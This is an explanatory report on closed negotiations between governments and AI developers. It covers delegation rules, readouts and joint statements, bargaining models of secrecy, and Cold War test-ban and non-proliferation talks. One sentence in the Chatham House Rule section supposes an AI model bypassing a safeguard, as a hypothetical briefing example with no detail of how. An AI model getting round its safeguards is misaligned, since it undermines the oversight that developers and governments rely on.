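# Closed talks between governments and AI developers: who is in the room, what stays private and what is published

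## What a closed negotiation format consists of

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty people in Paris and by video link to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), NDTV reported in *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Researchers, heads of government and heads of AI laboratories took part. The Élysée, the president's office, published the resulting text online that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

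A negotiation's format is the set of rules on who attends, how many people each side may bring, what goes on record, what participants may repeat afterwards and what is published. The format is closed when the press and public are kept out. Governments negotiated much of Cold War arms control this way and still conduct a good deal of ordinary diplomacy behind closed doors. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer participants. Their executives joined a summit of governments on AI safety in 2023, and in Paris three years later companies signed the same text as states.

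### The host's choices

A closed negotiation format starts with who is invited and how much notice they get. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, invited AI executives to its summit at Évian in June 2026. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counted this as only the second time in 52 years that G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal summit session. The first was a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. France hosted both summits, so the host's habits may explain the invitations better than any G7 rule. dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026) noted that no official representative of the European Union appeared among the participants in the November meeting, although the EU sets common rules in many fields. According to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026), Japan's chief cabinet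 secretary said that the French invitation had arrived only in the second half of the week before. A few days' notice leaves a government little time to settle its own position, and even less to negotiate a draft.

The host then decides how many people each party may bring. If the host caps the number, each party sends a limited delegation, for instance a leader and one adviser. The European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet, has a looser cap. In a written answer printed by UK Parliament (2004), a Foreign Office minister put it at 20 people per member state, not counting technical staff for security and logistics. That cap applies to access to the building, and fewer people sit at the table. According to a summary of the rules on the blog Grahnlaw (2009), the members are the national leaders and the president of the European Commission, and even foreign ministers need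 a specific decision to take part.

When ministers rather than leaders meet, as the Council of the EU, the cap on delegation size can change from one agenda item to the next. The minister's 2004 answer gave no fixed maximum for these meetings; the number depended on the size of the room and the nature of the discussion. Article 20 of the Council's rules of procedure allows the chair to limit how many people each delegation has in the room for a particular item, unless the Council decides otherwise. If the chair sets the limit low enough, the result is a restricted session, a part of a meeting open only to named principals and few or no advisers, without press or observers, such as when two presidents send their staff out for the last half hour of a summit.

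Negotiations can be closed to different degrees. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on UN Security Council procedure, other UN members may watch the Council's formal private meetings if the Council agrees, but they may not attend its informal consultations. British representatives have justified private meetings as a place for "exploratory discussion" (on Western Sahara in 1975) and for careful work "away from the glare of immediate publicity" (on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991).

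Who speaks, and in what order, matters because in a meeting of a few hours the first speaker has a fair chance of setting the terms for everyone else. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports, citing an OpenAI official, that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman sat next to President Trump at the Évian lunch and spoke before the other executives.

Record-keeping is a separate matter from attendance. In a study of the Security Council's working methods, Reid found that the Council's informal consultations leave no written records. She quoted a French representative who said in 1994 that such meetings "have no official existence" even though the Council did all its work in them. Without an agreed record, delegations that later dispute what somebody conceded have only their memories and their own notes to rely on.

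The best-known rule on what participants may repeat is the Chatham House Rule, from the London policy institute Chatham House. Participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who attended. An official who hears from a developer that a model bypassed a safeguard may therefore warn her ministry about the weakness, but may not say which company told her. Some organisers set stricter terms. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule* describes a version in which participants may not even disclose that they learned the information at that meeting, and Chatham House itself keeps an "off the record" option for when the Rule is not strict enough. The OpenAI official told reporters that at the Évian lunch Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared a proposed AI forum to the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates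 financial regulation. Under the Chatham House Rule, the official could have repeated the comparison but not attributed it to Carney, so the lunch evidently had looser terms or someone broke its rules.

The host usually drafts the text and circulates it, and the other parties can then ask for changes, sign, or stay out. Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, the government objected that the declaration offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Parties that arrive after the first group has agreed a text can still join if it is open for endorsement, as the Paris Call is, but this does not reopen the wording.

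### Back channels and the three tracks

A negotiation can run in several formats at once. In a back channel, a few senior people negotiate privately alongside the official talks. During SALT, the American–Soviet talks on strategic arms that began in 1969, Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin negotiated in Washington while the official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna.

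Diplomats also sort talks by the standing of the people in them, and number the resulting tracks:

- **Track 1** means talks among officials. In September 2026 Chinese and American teams discussed AI during consultations on trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", the stock vocabulary of official accounts.
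- **Track 1.5** brings officials and private persons into the same room. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which a University of California institute runs, seats foreign and defence ministry staff beside academics.
- **Track 2** involves private persons only, such as academics and former officials. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites recurring meetings of American and Chinese experts, among them a series by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, where participants have worked through military and safety scenarios in simulations and tabletop exercises.

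Chief executives do not fit easily into the system of diplomatic tracks. A lunch of presidents and company heads counts as Track 1.5 because it brings together officials and private persons. But the private persons in older Track 1.5 talks were mostly scholars who could not make commitments on anyone's behalf, while the head of a frontier developer can order a change to a model's release the next morning.

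### What comes out of the room

The possible outputs differ in who makes a commitment and how much an outsider can verify. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Output | Who takes on a commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nobody, at least in public | At most, that the meeting took place |
| Separate readouts | Nobody jointly; each party answers for its own account | Whether the accounts match |
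| Chair's summary | The host alone | What the host chose to record, and whether any participant disputes it |
| Joint statement | The parties that accepted the wording, politically | The exact words, and who stayed out |
| Signed voluntary commitment | Each signatory by name, without legal force | Whether a signatory did what it promised, if the promise names an act and a date |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it, under international law | The text, the list of parties and, where the treaty provides for them, declarations and inspections |

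When talks produce no published text, the public depends on people who describe them to reporters. On the eve of the session with executives at Évian, G7 leaders discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use American frontier models that Washington had just closed to foreigners. This is known from three unnamed diplomatic sources in a Reuters dispatch, published by The Straits Times as *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. One of them said that no statement on the subject was expected.

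A readout is one party's public account, which the others have not approved. After the summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, each government issued one, and both announced a channel for AI incidents. The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for what others call AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as a single page, light on detail. A claim that rests on one side's readout is evidence of what that side wants the public to believe was agreed, and the obvious way to test it is to compare it with the other side's readout.

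Official accounts can mislead by omission. The British government's account of the November meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), covers cancer treatment, the UK's AI Security Institute and British plans for the G20, but does not mention the Paris Call. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, posted a long summary of her own remarks that left out Japan's decision not to join the outcome document. ASCII.jp reported that decision in *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

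Besides its own remarks, the host of a meeting can publish a chair's summary, which describes the whole discussion on the host's authority and does not commit the participants. This suits meetings where most participants agree but a few would refuse to sign a joint text. Readers of the announcement can easily miss that the document has this status. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies on testing models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), but the document Britain published on that session was a chair's statement.

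A joint statement is the most common kind of agreed statement, a text whose wording the parties have accepted. In SALT, "agreed statement" also had a narrower meaning: a formal interpretation attached to a treaty. A joint statement's commitments are political and often vague, but it shows who disagrees. When 58 countries backed the February 2025 declaration in Paris, for example, readers of The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* could see that the United States and the United Kingdom had not.

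Voluntary commitments are public promises that no court or treaty body can enforce as such. Some are easy to test. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Because the promise named a document and a deadline, a civil society group could later check whether the companies had complied. ITU reports that the group found six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Paris Call will be harder to assess. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. But the Élysée's communiqué on the meeting gave no timetable or penalties, as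 Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and some treaties also provide for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an organisation in The Hague inspects chemical plants, including commercial ones. The companies that own the plants are not parties to the convention, but states apply its duties to them through national law.

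This ranking orders outputs by how firmly they commit people, which is a poor guide to their substance. A treaty can contain little, and two separate readouts can announce something as concrete as an incident channel. One meeting can also produce several outputs. On 9 November the Élysée published the French text of the Call, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), alongside its own communiqué, and London and Tokyo published separate accounts. Readers need to know which document a quotation comes from, because only the Call is signed.

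### Three kinds of secrecy

People who call a meeting secret may mean any of three things.

The meeting itself may be secret. When Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 1971, the public learned of the trip only after he had returned. Outsiders who do not know that talks are happening cannot object to them or ask to take part.

Much more often, the meeting is public knowledge but the discussion is private. The UN Security Council announces and numbers its closed meetings. The public document for one in November 2023 is the single-page *Official communiqué of the 9486th (closed) meeting of the Security Council* (2023), whose title includes the date and place. Outsiders know whom to question about such a meeting, but cannot tell who argued for what.

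Finally, the parties may keep the terms of their agreement private. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new process between the White House and AI companies remain confidential, though the process could influence how advanced AI is developed. The public may know that such an arrangement exists, and even who belongs to it, but still be unable to tell whether a company is complying with it.

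These forms of secrecy vary independently. Negotiators can keep a back channel hidden for months and then publish the resulting treaty, while leaders can pose for photographs before a lunch that produces no text. Secrecy about the terms does the most lasting damage to accountability, because outsiders can hold the parties to a published text even if the discussion was private.

### Why governments want developers in the room

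Governments invite developers because the companies hold the models, the test results and the records of incidents. In the autumn of 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, telephoned or met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. State testing bodies also rely on the companies. The American one works with the laboratories to test models before their release, according to Capacity's *Global AI leadership shakeup*, and in 2023 Sunak thanked companies for deepening Britain's "privileged access" to their models. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* lists among the aims of the Bletchley summit a venue where companies could present and improve their safety frameworks. Burnham also asked Amodei and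 Hassabis what governments should be doing, so they were advising on rules that would govern their own firms as well as providing information.

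## What secrecy does to bargaining

Negotiators usually answer to people outside the room. A minister answers to parliament and voters, and a chief executive answers to a board. Secrecy changes what those people can see and when. Political scientists and economists have modelled these effects since the 1980s. Secrecy makes a good compromise possible in some of their models and hides a bad one in others.

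### Bargaining at two tables

Much of this work goes back to *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification need not involve a vote. For example, it fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Constituents can only accept or reject the agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks at Level I.

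Putnam calls all the agreements that a set of constituents would accept their win-set. Two sides can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a larger win-set also makes a negotiator easier to press for concessions. A negotiator with demanding constituents can say, perhaps truthfully, that they would never accept the proposal. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. The tactic fails when the win-sets shrink so far that they no longer overlap. Before the Falklands war, London or Buenos Aires rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

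Putnam first assumes that the negotiator has no preferences of his own and only wants a deal that his constituents will like. He later relaxes this assumption, and his main case suggests why. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national product, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed. Some American negotiators invited foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Both tactics would probably have failed if the talks had been broadcast live.

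The two-level game also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Closed talks tend to raise the risk of involuntary defection, since a negotiator who consults nobody learns late what her constituents will reject. Putnam mentions a starker case, the American and Iranian talks on trading arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but it could not have been ratified, and the talks collapsed as soon as the public heard of them.

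### Public and private threats

Publicity can make a negotiator believable. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled an international crisis as a war of attrition in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. A leader who backs down faces audience costs, meaning punishment at home for retreating from a public stand, and these grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who would eventually back down therefore has reason to do so early, so one who keeps escalating shows that he is probably serious.

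Fearon assumes that the domestic audience sees the threat and will punish a retreat, and that the opponent knows it will. His model then predicts that, once a crisis has begun, publicly known military strength has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which should favour democracies.

Critics of these assumptions argue that leaders seldom make threats they cannot back out of, and that voters may care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept their word. Later statistical work on military disputes found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies, because elites can punish a leader too. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, asked what punishments citizens ought to choose. Citizens in their model care about how a crisis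 turns out and value a punishment for how it changes leaders' behaviour beforehand, so they need not dislike a retreat in itself.

Diplomats often make private threats, which would be worthless if audience costs were the only source of credibility. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains why these threats can work with a model in which the side receiving the threat also has an audience. A public ultimatum makes it harder for the sender to back down, but it also makes any concession by the receiver humiliating, so the receiver may fight over something it would otherwise have given up. A private threat is less credible but easier to give in to. In equilibrium the two effects can offset each other, and a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. The paper illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute, which Britain and the United States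 settled in 1903 after Theodore Roosevelt had privately let London know that he was prepared to use force.

Reputation also gives private statements some credibility. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites work by Anne Sartori in which a state avoids bluffing because it will need others to believe it next time. This works only if the parties expect to meet again. A regulator and a company that will meet again over a new model in a few months satisfy that condition better than many pairs of states in a crisis.

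### Posturing for the people at home

Most negotiations, unlike arms crises, depend more on concessions than on threats, and being watched by constituents can affect what a representative will concede. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) models constituents who do not know whether their representative shares their preferences. In open-door bargaining, they judge his loyalty by the positions he takes. Even a loyal representative then has reason to take a harder line than he thinks wise, and to risk a breakdown, because a reasonable compromise could make him look disloyal. In closed-door bargaining, constituents see only the result, so he loses the incentive to posture, but a disloyal representative can also follow his own preferences with less fear of discovery. Whether constituents should prefer open doors depends on whether they stand to lose more from a disloyal representative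 or from posturing that prevents a deal.

Negotiators may want to prove their skill as well as their loyalty. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith assume that the people who send negotiators are unsure how skilled those negotiators are at judging what the other side will accept. In their model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when observed than they would behind closed doors, to appear skilled. The paper's title adapts Woodrow Wilson's 1918 demand for open covenants "openly arrived at" to describe public agreements negotiated in private.

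Open talks can also help a negotiator who answers to a constituency, such as a parliament. In the model in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, one of two bargainers represents a constituency that must approve the final deal whether the talks are open or closed. In open talks, the constituents can also end the negotiation after they see the other side reject an offer. Because the other side knows this, it is more reluctant to reject offers, and the representative can ask for more.

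### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government and an AI company bargain over how strictly the company must test its models before release, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10 (the strictest regime anyone has proposed). The public will accept 5 or more, and the company's board will accept 7 or less. The win-sets therefore overlap from 5 to 7. A deal at 6 is worth 2 units more to each side than no deal.

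Suppose the minister and the company negotiate in public. To show resolve, the minister opens at 9 and the company at 3. Each point a side visibly concedes lowers its payoff by 1, because voters or shareholders think less of a negotiator who gives ground. To meet at 6, each side must concede 3 points, so it loses 3 to get a deal worth 2. Both do better by walking away, even though the voters and shareholders would have accepted the deal.

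Choosing a different deal in the overlap does not help because, under the table's assumptions, every deal from 5 to 7 is worth 2 units to each side.

| Deal at | Government retreats by | Company retreats by | Government's net result | Company's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The two retreats always add up to 6, the distance between the opening positions, but the deal creates only 4 units of value, so no division of the gains can leave both parties better off. Both would still gain from a deal at 6 if they lost less than two-thirds of a unit of value for each unit of retreat, or if they had opened closer together. If they had opened at 7 and 5, each would have retreated by 1 and come out 1 ahead. But a minister who opens at 7 in public looks softer than a rival who promises 9, which is Stasavage's point about posturing.

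In private, the same two people can open at 9 and 3, or skip the opening offers, and settle at 6. Retreating carries no penalty because nobody outside sees it, so each side keeps its 2 units.

The result changes if the minister wants an agreement for reasons of his own, perhaps because the company will announce a large investment before an election. He accepts 3 in private, then describes the new regime as strict at the press conference. The public would have rejected anything below 5, but it has only his description to go on. In open talks, he would have had to retreat from 9 to 3 in front of the voters and take a penalty of 6 units. The penalty for retreating in public prevented the good deal, and it would have prevented this one too. Secrecy removed both the posturing and the accountability, because both depended on the public watching.

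Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a similar exchange between states, in which a foreign power grants a leader a diplomatic visit in return for a concession. If a domestic challenger could watch the whole bargain, the leader would do better to avoid it. When the talks are private, the challenger sees the visit but only sometimes learns the size of the concession, which makes the trade possible. In the model, these exchanges always benefit the foreign power.

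If a minister privately agreed to terms weaker than the public's minimum, publishing them afterwards would expose this, unless the text promised only something vague like "robust evaluation". But if the terms met that minimum, even a precise text would not show voters that the company's board would have accepted stricter ones.

### What small numbers add and what they cost

Holding talks in private and limiting the size of delegations are separate choices, though hosts often make both. A small group works faster. At five minutes each, the fifty or so people at the Paris meeting of November 2026 would have needed more than four hours for one round of statements, while six people would need half an hour.

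Small groups also make it easier to be candid. A conditional offer ("we could accept 6 if you gave us another year") reveals that the speaker would settle for 6, and negotiators hesitate to reveal that in front of note-takers from other ministries. The risk of leaks grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each person in a meeting independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n people is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 8 per cent for four people and 55 per cent for forty. Real leaks are not independent, and a single principal may leak on purpose, but group size still affects the risk.

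High-level talks can lose the advantage of secrecy. Writing about direct talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min warned that the higher the level at which talks begin, the less likely they are to be truly private. A meeting between two leaders draws public attention, and both may posture instead of discussing substance. Katagiri and Min would rather have lower-level officials work through the issues privately first.

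Small groups also leave out people with relevant expertise. A minister and a chief executive can agree on a test without an engineer present, and then discover that nobody can run it or that every existing model passes it. Henry Kissinger's back channel during SALT carried this risk because for months he kept it secret from the American delegation negotiating the same treaty.

Secrecy also weakens support for an agreement at home. People who had no part in it have little reason to defend it, and some of them will have to carry it out. According to Putnam, the Bonn bargain held because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. The negotiators also spent much of their effort on whether Carter could deliver. A small group that leaves out the finance ministry or the key senators may reach agreement sooner, only for it to fail at Level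 II, where it needs domestic approval.

### What the tests found

Comparing the success rates of closed and open talks is unreliable because the parties choose the format, and failed secret talks often leave no trace. Suppose governments hold 100 secret negotiations, of which 30 end in an announced agreement. If only 10 of the 70 failures leak, a historian who counts the known cases will find 30 successes in 40, or 75 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. The bias can also run the other way if governments save closed talks for their hardest disputes, which makes secrecy look less useful than it is.

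Selection effects also make it hard to measure audience costs, the punishment leaders face for backing down from a threat. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* showed that because states choose which disputes to enter, the crises historians can study are not a representative sample of the disputes that could have become crises. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* applies this point to audience costs. Leaders who would be punished most for backing down take care not to do so, so the largest audience costs go unobserved. A proper test has to estimate the costs leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. Finding few punished bluffers in the historical record could mean that audience costs barely exist or that they are large enough to deter leaders from bluffing.

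Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, avoided part of this problem by studying a single crisis. They digitised more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 and used machine learning to classify Soviet public statements, Soviet private statements and White House assessments of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions influenced those assessments most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier. This fits Kurizaki's and Sartori's accounts better than the view that private statements are cheap talk. But the study covers one confrontation from one side's files, and Soviet leaders chose what to say in private. It also measures belief, and a government can believe its opponent without reaching an agreement with it.

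By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in hypothetical crises with randomly varied features. Both public and private threats made the country seem more resolute, public threats slightly more so. Random assignment removes the selection problem, but the participants were ordinary citizens imagining what a foreign ministry would conclude, while the Berlin documents record officials' actual conclusions.

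Some of the best evidence on whether closed doors improve the quality of argument comes from central banking. In 1993 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, learned that staff had kept transcripts of their private meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the discussions before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later used computational text analysis to compare newer members with veterans. Once they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, the newer members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also engaged less in back-and-forth with colleagues. Members had not chosen the change for themselves, so selection bias is less of a problem in these studies than in comparisons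 of treaties. But the setting is less like a negotiation than treaty talks are, because the committee's members work for one institution and must make a decision at every meeting, whereas a government and a company can walk away.

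## Arms-control talks between states, 1963 to 1978

Arms-control negotiators could also walk away, and they sometimes did so for years at a time. Even so, between 1963 and 1978 the United States, the Soviet Union and a changing group of other states reached four agreements through talks that were at least partly private. The agreements banned most nuclear tests, limited the spread of nuclear weapons, set the first ceilings on strategic missiles and created common rules for nuclear exports. Most of the papers since made public are American or British, so Soviet reasoning is known mainly from Western notes.

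### The test ban: from Geneva to Moscow

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, and fear of fallout increased pressure for a ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out whether anyone could police one. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts would detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

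Diplomats argued over those two questions in Geneva from October 1958 until early 1962, and then in a new committee of eighteen nations. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. Later President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, and at the end of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted that he would accept two or three. The numbers were close, but the two sides never agreed on how an inspection would work. Both also had domestic reasons not to compromise. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

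The Geneva conference of 1958 to 1962 failed with the same three parties that later succeeded in Moscow, so the small number of parties cannot explain the different outcomes. Publicity may explain some of the difference. Harold Brown, the American delegation's scientific adviser, complained in December 1959 that Soviet scientists accepted in private American claims about muffled underground explosions, then denied them in public sessions.

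Secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, led to new talks, which Kennedy announced in a speech on 10 June 1963. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, few people in the American government had known of the decision beforehand. Averell Harriman, who was to lead the American delegation, told a planning meeting three days after the speech that he was not optimistic. On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Western powers had presented a similar draft the previous August. Both sides had therefore publicly proposed the core of the agreement before the closed talks began, and the negotiators' main task was to separate it from the issues on which they still disagreed.

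Fifteen people, five from each country, met in Khrushchev's Kremlin office on the afternoon of 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev ruled out inspection almost at once, including the two or three visits he had earlier accepted. When Harriman denied any intention to spy, Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman answered that a man in the room could watch the cat, but said he saw no value in a long argument. Underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors, dropped out of the negotiation that afternoon, as did a Western proposal for the two sides' scientists to meet.

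Another obstacle was France, which had nuclear weapons but no seat at the talks. The Soviet draft mentioned France, and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, said he did not see how anyone could get France to join the treaty. Khrushchev agreed to leave out the mention of France. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and two days later the American delegation still feared that he would hold up the test ban to get it.

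Three delegations were present, but there were in effect only two bargaining positions. Harriman talked alone with Macmillan after a lunch in London before flying on to Moscow. Harriman (1963) recorded in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that Macmillan promised to have Hailsham support the American position on any disputed point. Hailsham acknowledged that his instruction was to accept whatever the Americans and Russians agreed on a three-environment ban. Macmillan also agreed that Harriman should raise China with Khrushchev alone.

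### Who could read the cables

Harriman's cables home were marked "Ban", which restricted their handling and distribution. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* lists only six officials, including the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, who discussed Harriman's reports and instructions with the president at the White House. None was a serving military officer, and the group rejected a suggestion to bring the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, into a wider discussion. Three days later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the head of the CIA, John McCone, joined a meeting on how to handle Congress, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). McCone already had views on the clause that would let a party withdraw.

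The administration kept the Joint Chiefs at a distance with reason, because the Chiefs believed that American security depended on continued testing, and their opposition at Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty. On 9 July their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, suggested another study of whether an atmospheric ban would benefit the United States. McNamara did not want a formal discussion at that time, and Kennedy agreed. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reproduces notes on the exchange by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

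Keeping the negotiating group small only delayed the bargaining with the Joint Chiefs. After the treaty was signed, they supported it on the condition that nuclear testing continue and monitoring of the Soviet Union improve. Underground testing became routine, which made it easier for both superpowers to keep developing weapons. The negotiators had left underground tests out of the ban, which avoided the inspection dispute with Moscow and also preserved what the American military most wanted.

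The Senate influenced the text without taking part in the talks. Rusk's deputy, George Ball, doubted that the Senate would accept the Russians' proposed withdrawal clause, because it was broad enough to let a party leave for reasons unrelated to testing. The final clause requires "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" and three months' notice. Kennedy also arranged to reassure two senators, hoping to keep them from opposing the treaty before the negotiators had finished it.

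Washington and its delegation in Moscow disagreed over a non-aggression pact, even though the cables were restricted. White House officials joked that the delegation had "pact fever" and needed slowing down. President Kennedy later told Harriman to insist on wording that would not appear to promise the pact, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. Harriman thought he owed the Russians something on the pact because they had stopped tying it to the test ban. The communiqué committed the three governments to consult their allies about further discussions "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants", but no pact followed.

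During the talks the public learned little beyond a daily joint press statement. The three governments published the full treaty on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled it, together with the *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (American Presidency Project, 1963). The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. Any state could join, but amendments needed the votes of all three original parties. The US Senate approved the treaty that September. More than 100 states signed it, but France and China did not, and both tested in the atmosphere for years.

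The format of the Moscow talks was only one reason for this outcome. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Seaborg describes a trust that the two leaders had been building since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By July 1963 both wanted a limited ban. Closed talks helped them finish quickly, before opponents in either capital could organise.

### The non-proliferation treaty: two identical drafts

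Other states could join the test ban but had no part in writing it. For the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the superpowers worked through the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where other members could propose changes. The superpowers had also chosen the committee's members. According to a history of the American arms-control agency released by the U.S. State Department, Washington and Moscow set up the committee by bilateral agreement in 1961, and the UN General Assembly then endorsed its composition. Its members included five NATO states and countries outside both alliances, among them India, Mexico and Sweden. The American and Soviet representatives served as permanent co-chairmen.

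In the summer of 1967 the co-chairmen settled most of a text between themselves. NonPro Archive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023), a summary of a page from an American file, lists some of the trades. The two delegations recommended leaving Article III, on inspections, blank. The Americans accepted a new Soviet article on an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and a veto over amendments for each nuclear power. The Soviets agreed to leave out, for the time being, an article on security assurances for states that gave up nuclear weapons.

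On 24 August 1967, according to the United Nations yearbook, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This let each government sponsor a text without putting its name to the other's. Minutes of a later meeting, posted by the National Security Archive, show the Mexican delegate congratulating them as the "main co-authors" of a joint draft. America's allies had seen more than he had. NATO members had already received wording and interpretations that the United States reused in a memorandum for governments outside the committee.

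The blank article left open the hardest question, which was how Western Europe's own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, would fit with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The superpowers could not agree on this. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that after the drafts were presented, the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, still wanted a quick private deal on inspections and security assurances because he thought it would make the treaty easier to defend at the General Assembly. The committee therefore debated the draft in plenary session while its co-chairmen kept negotiating part of it in private.

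The other members did change the text. In the August 1967 version, nuclear disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as a statement of intention. Mexico and others asked for a binding undertaking, and the co-chairmen's revised draft of 18 January 1968 required each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Sweden then proposed that the race should end "at an early date" and that the parties should be able to review the treaty every five years. The co-chairmen put both proposals into their draft of 11 March. They accepted more changes in May, when the text reached the General Assembly.

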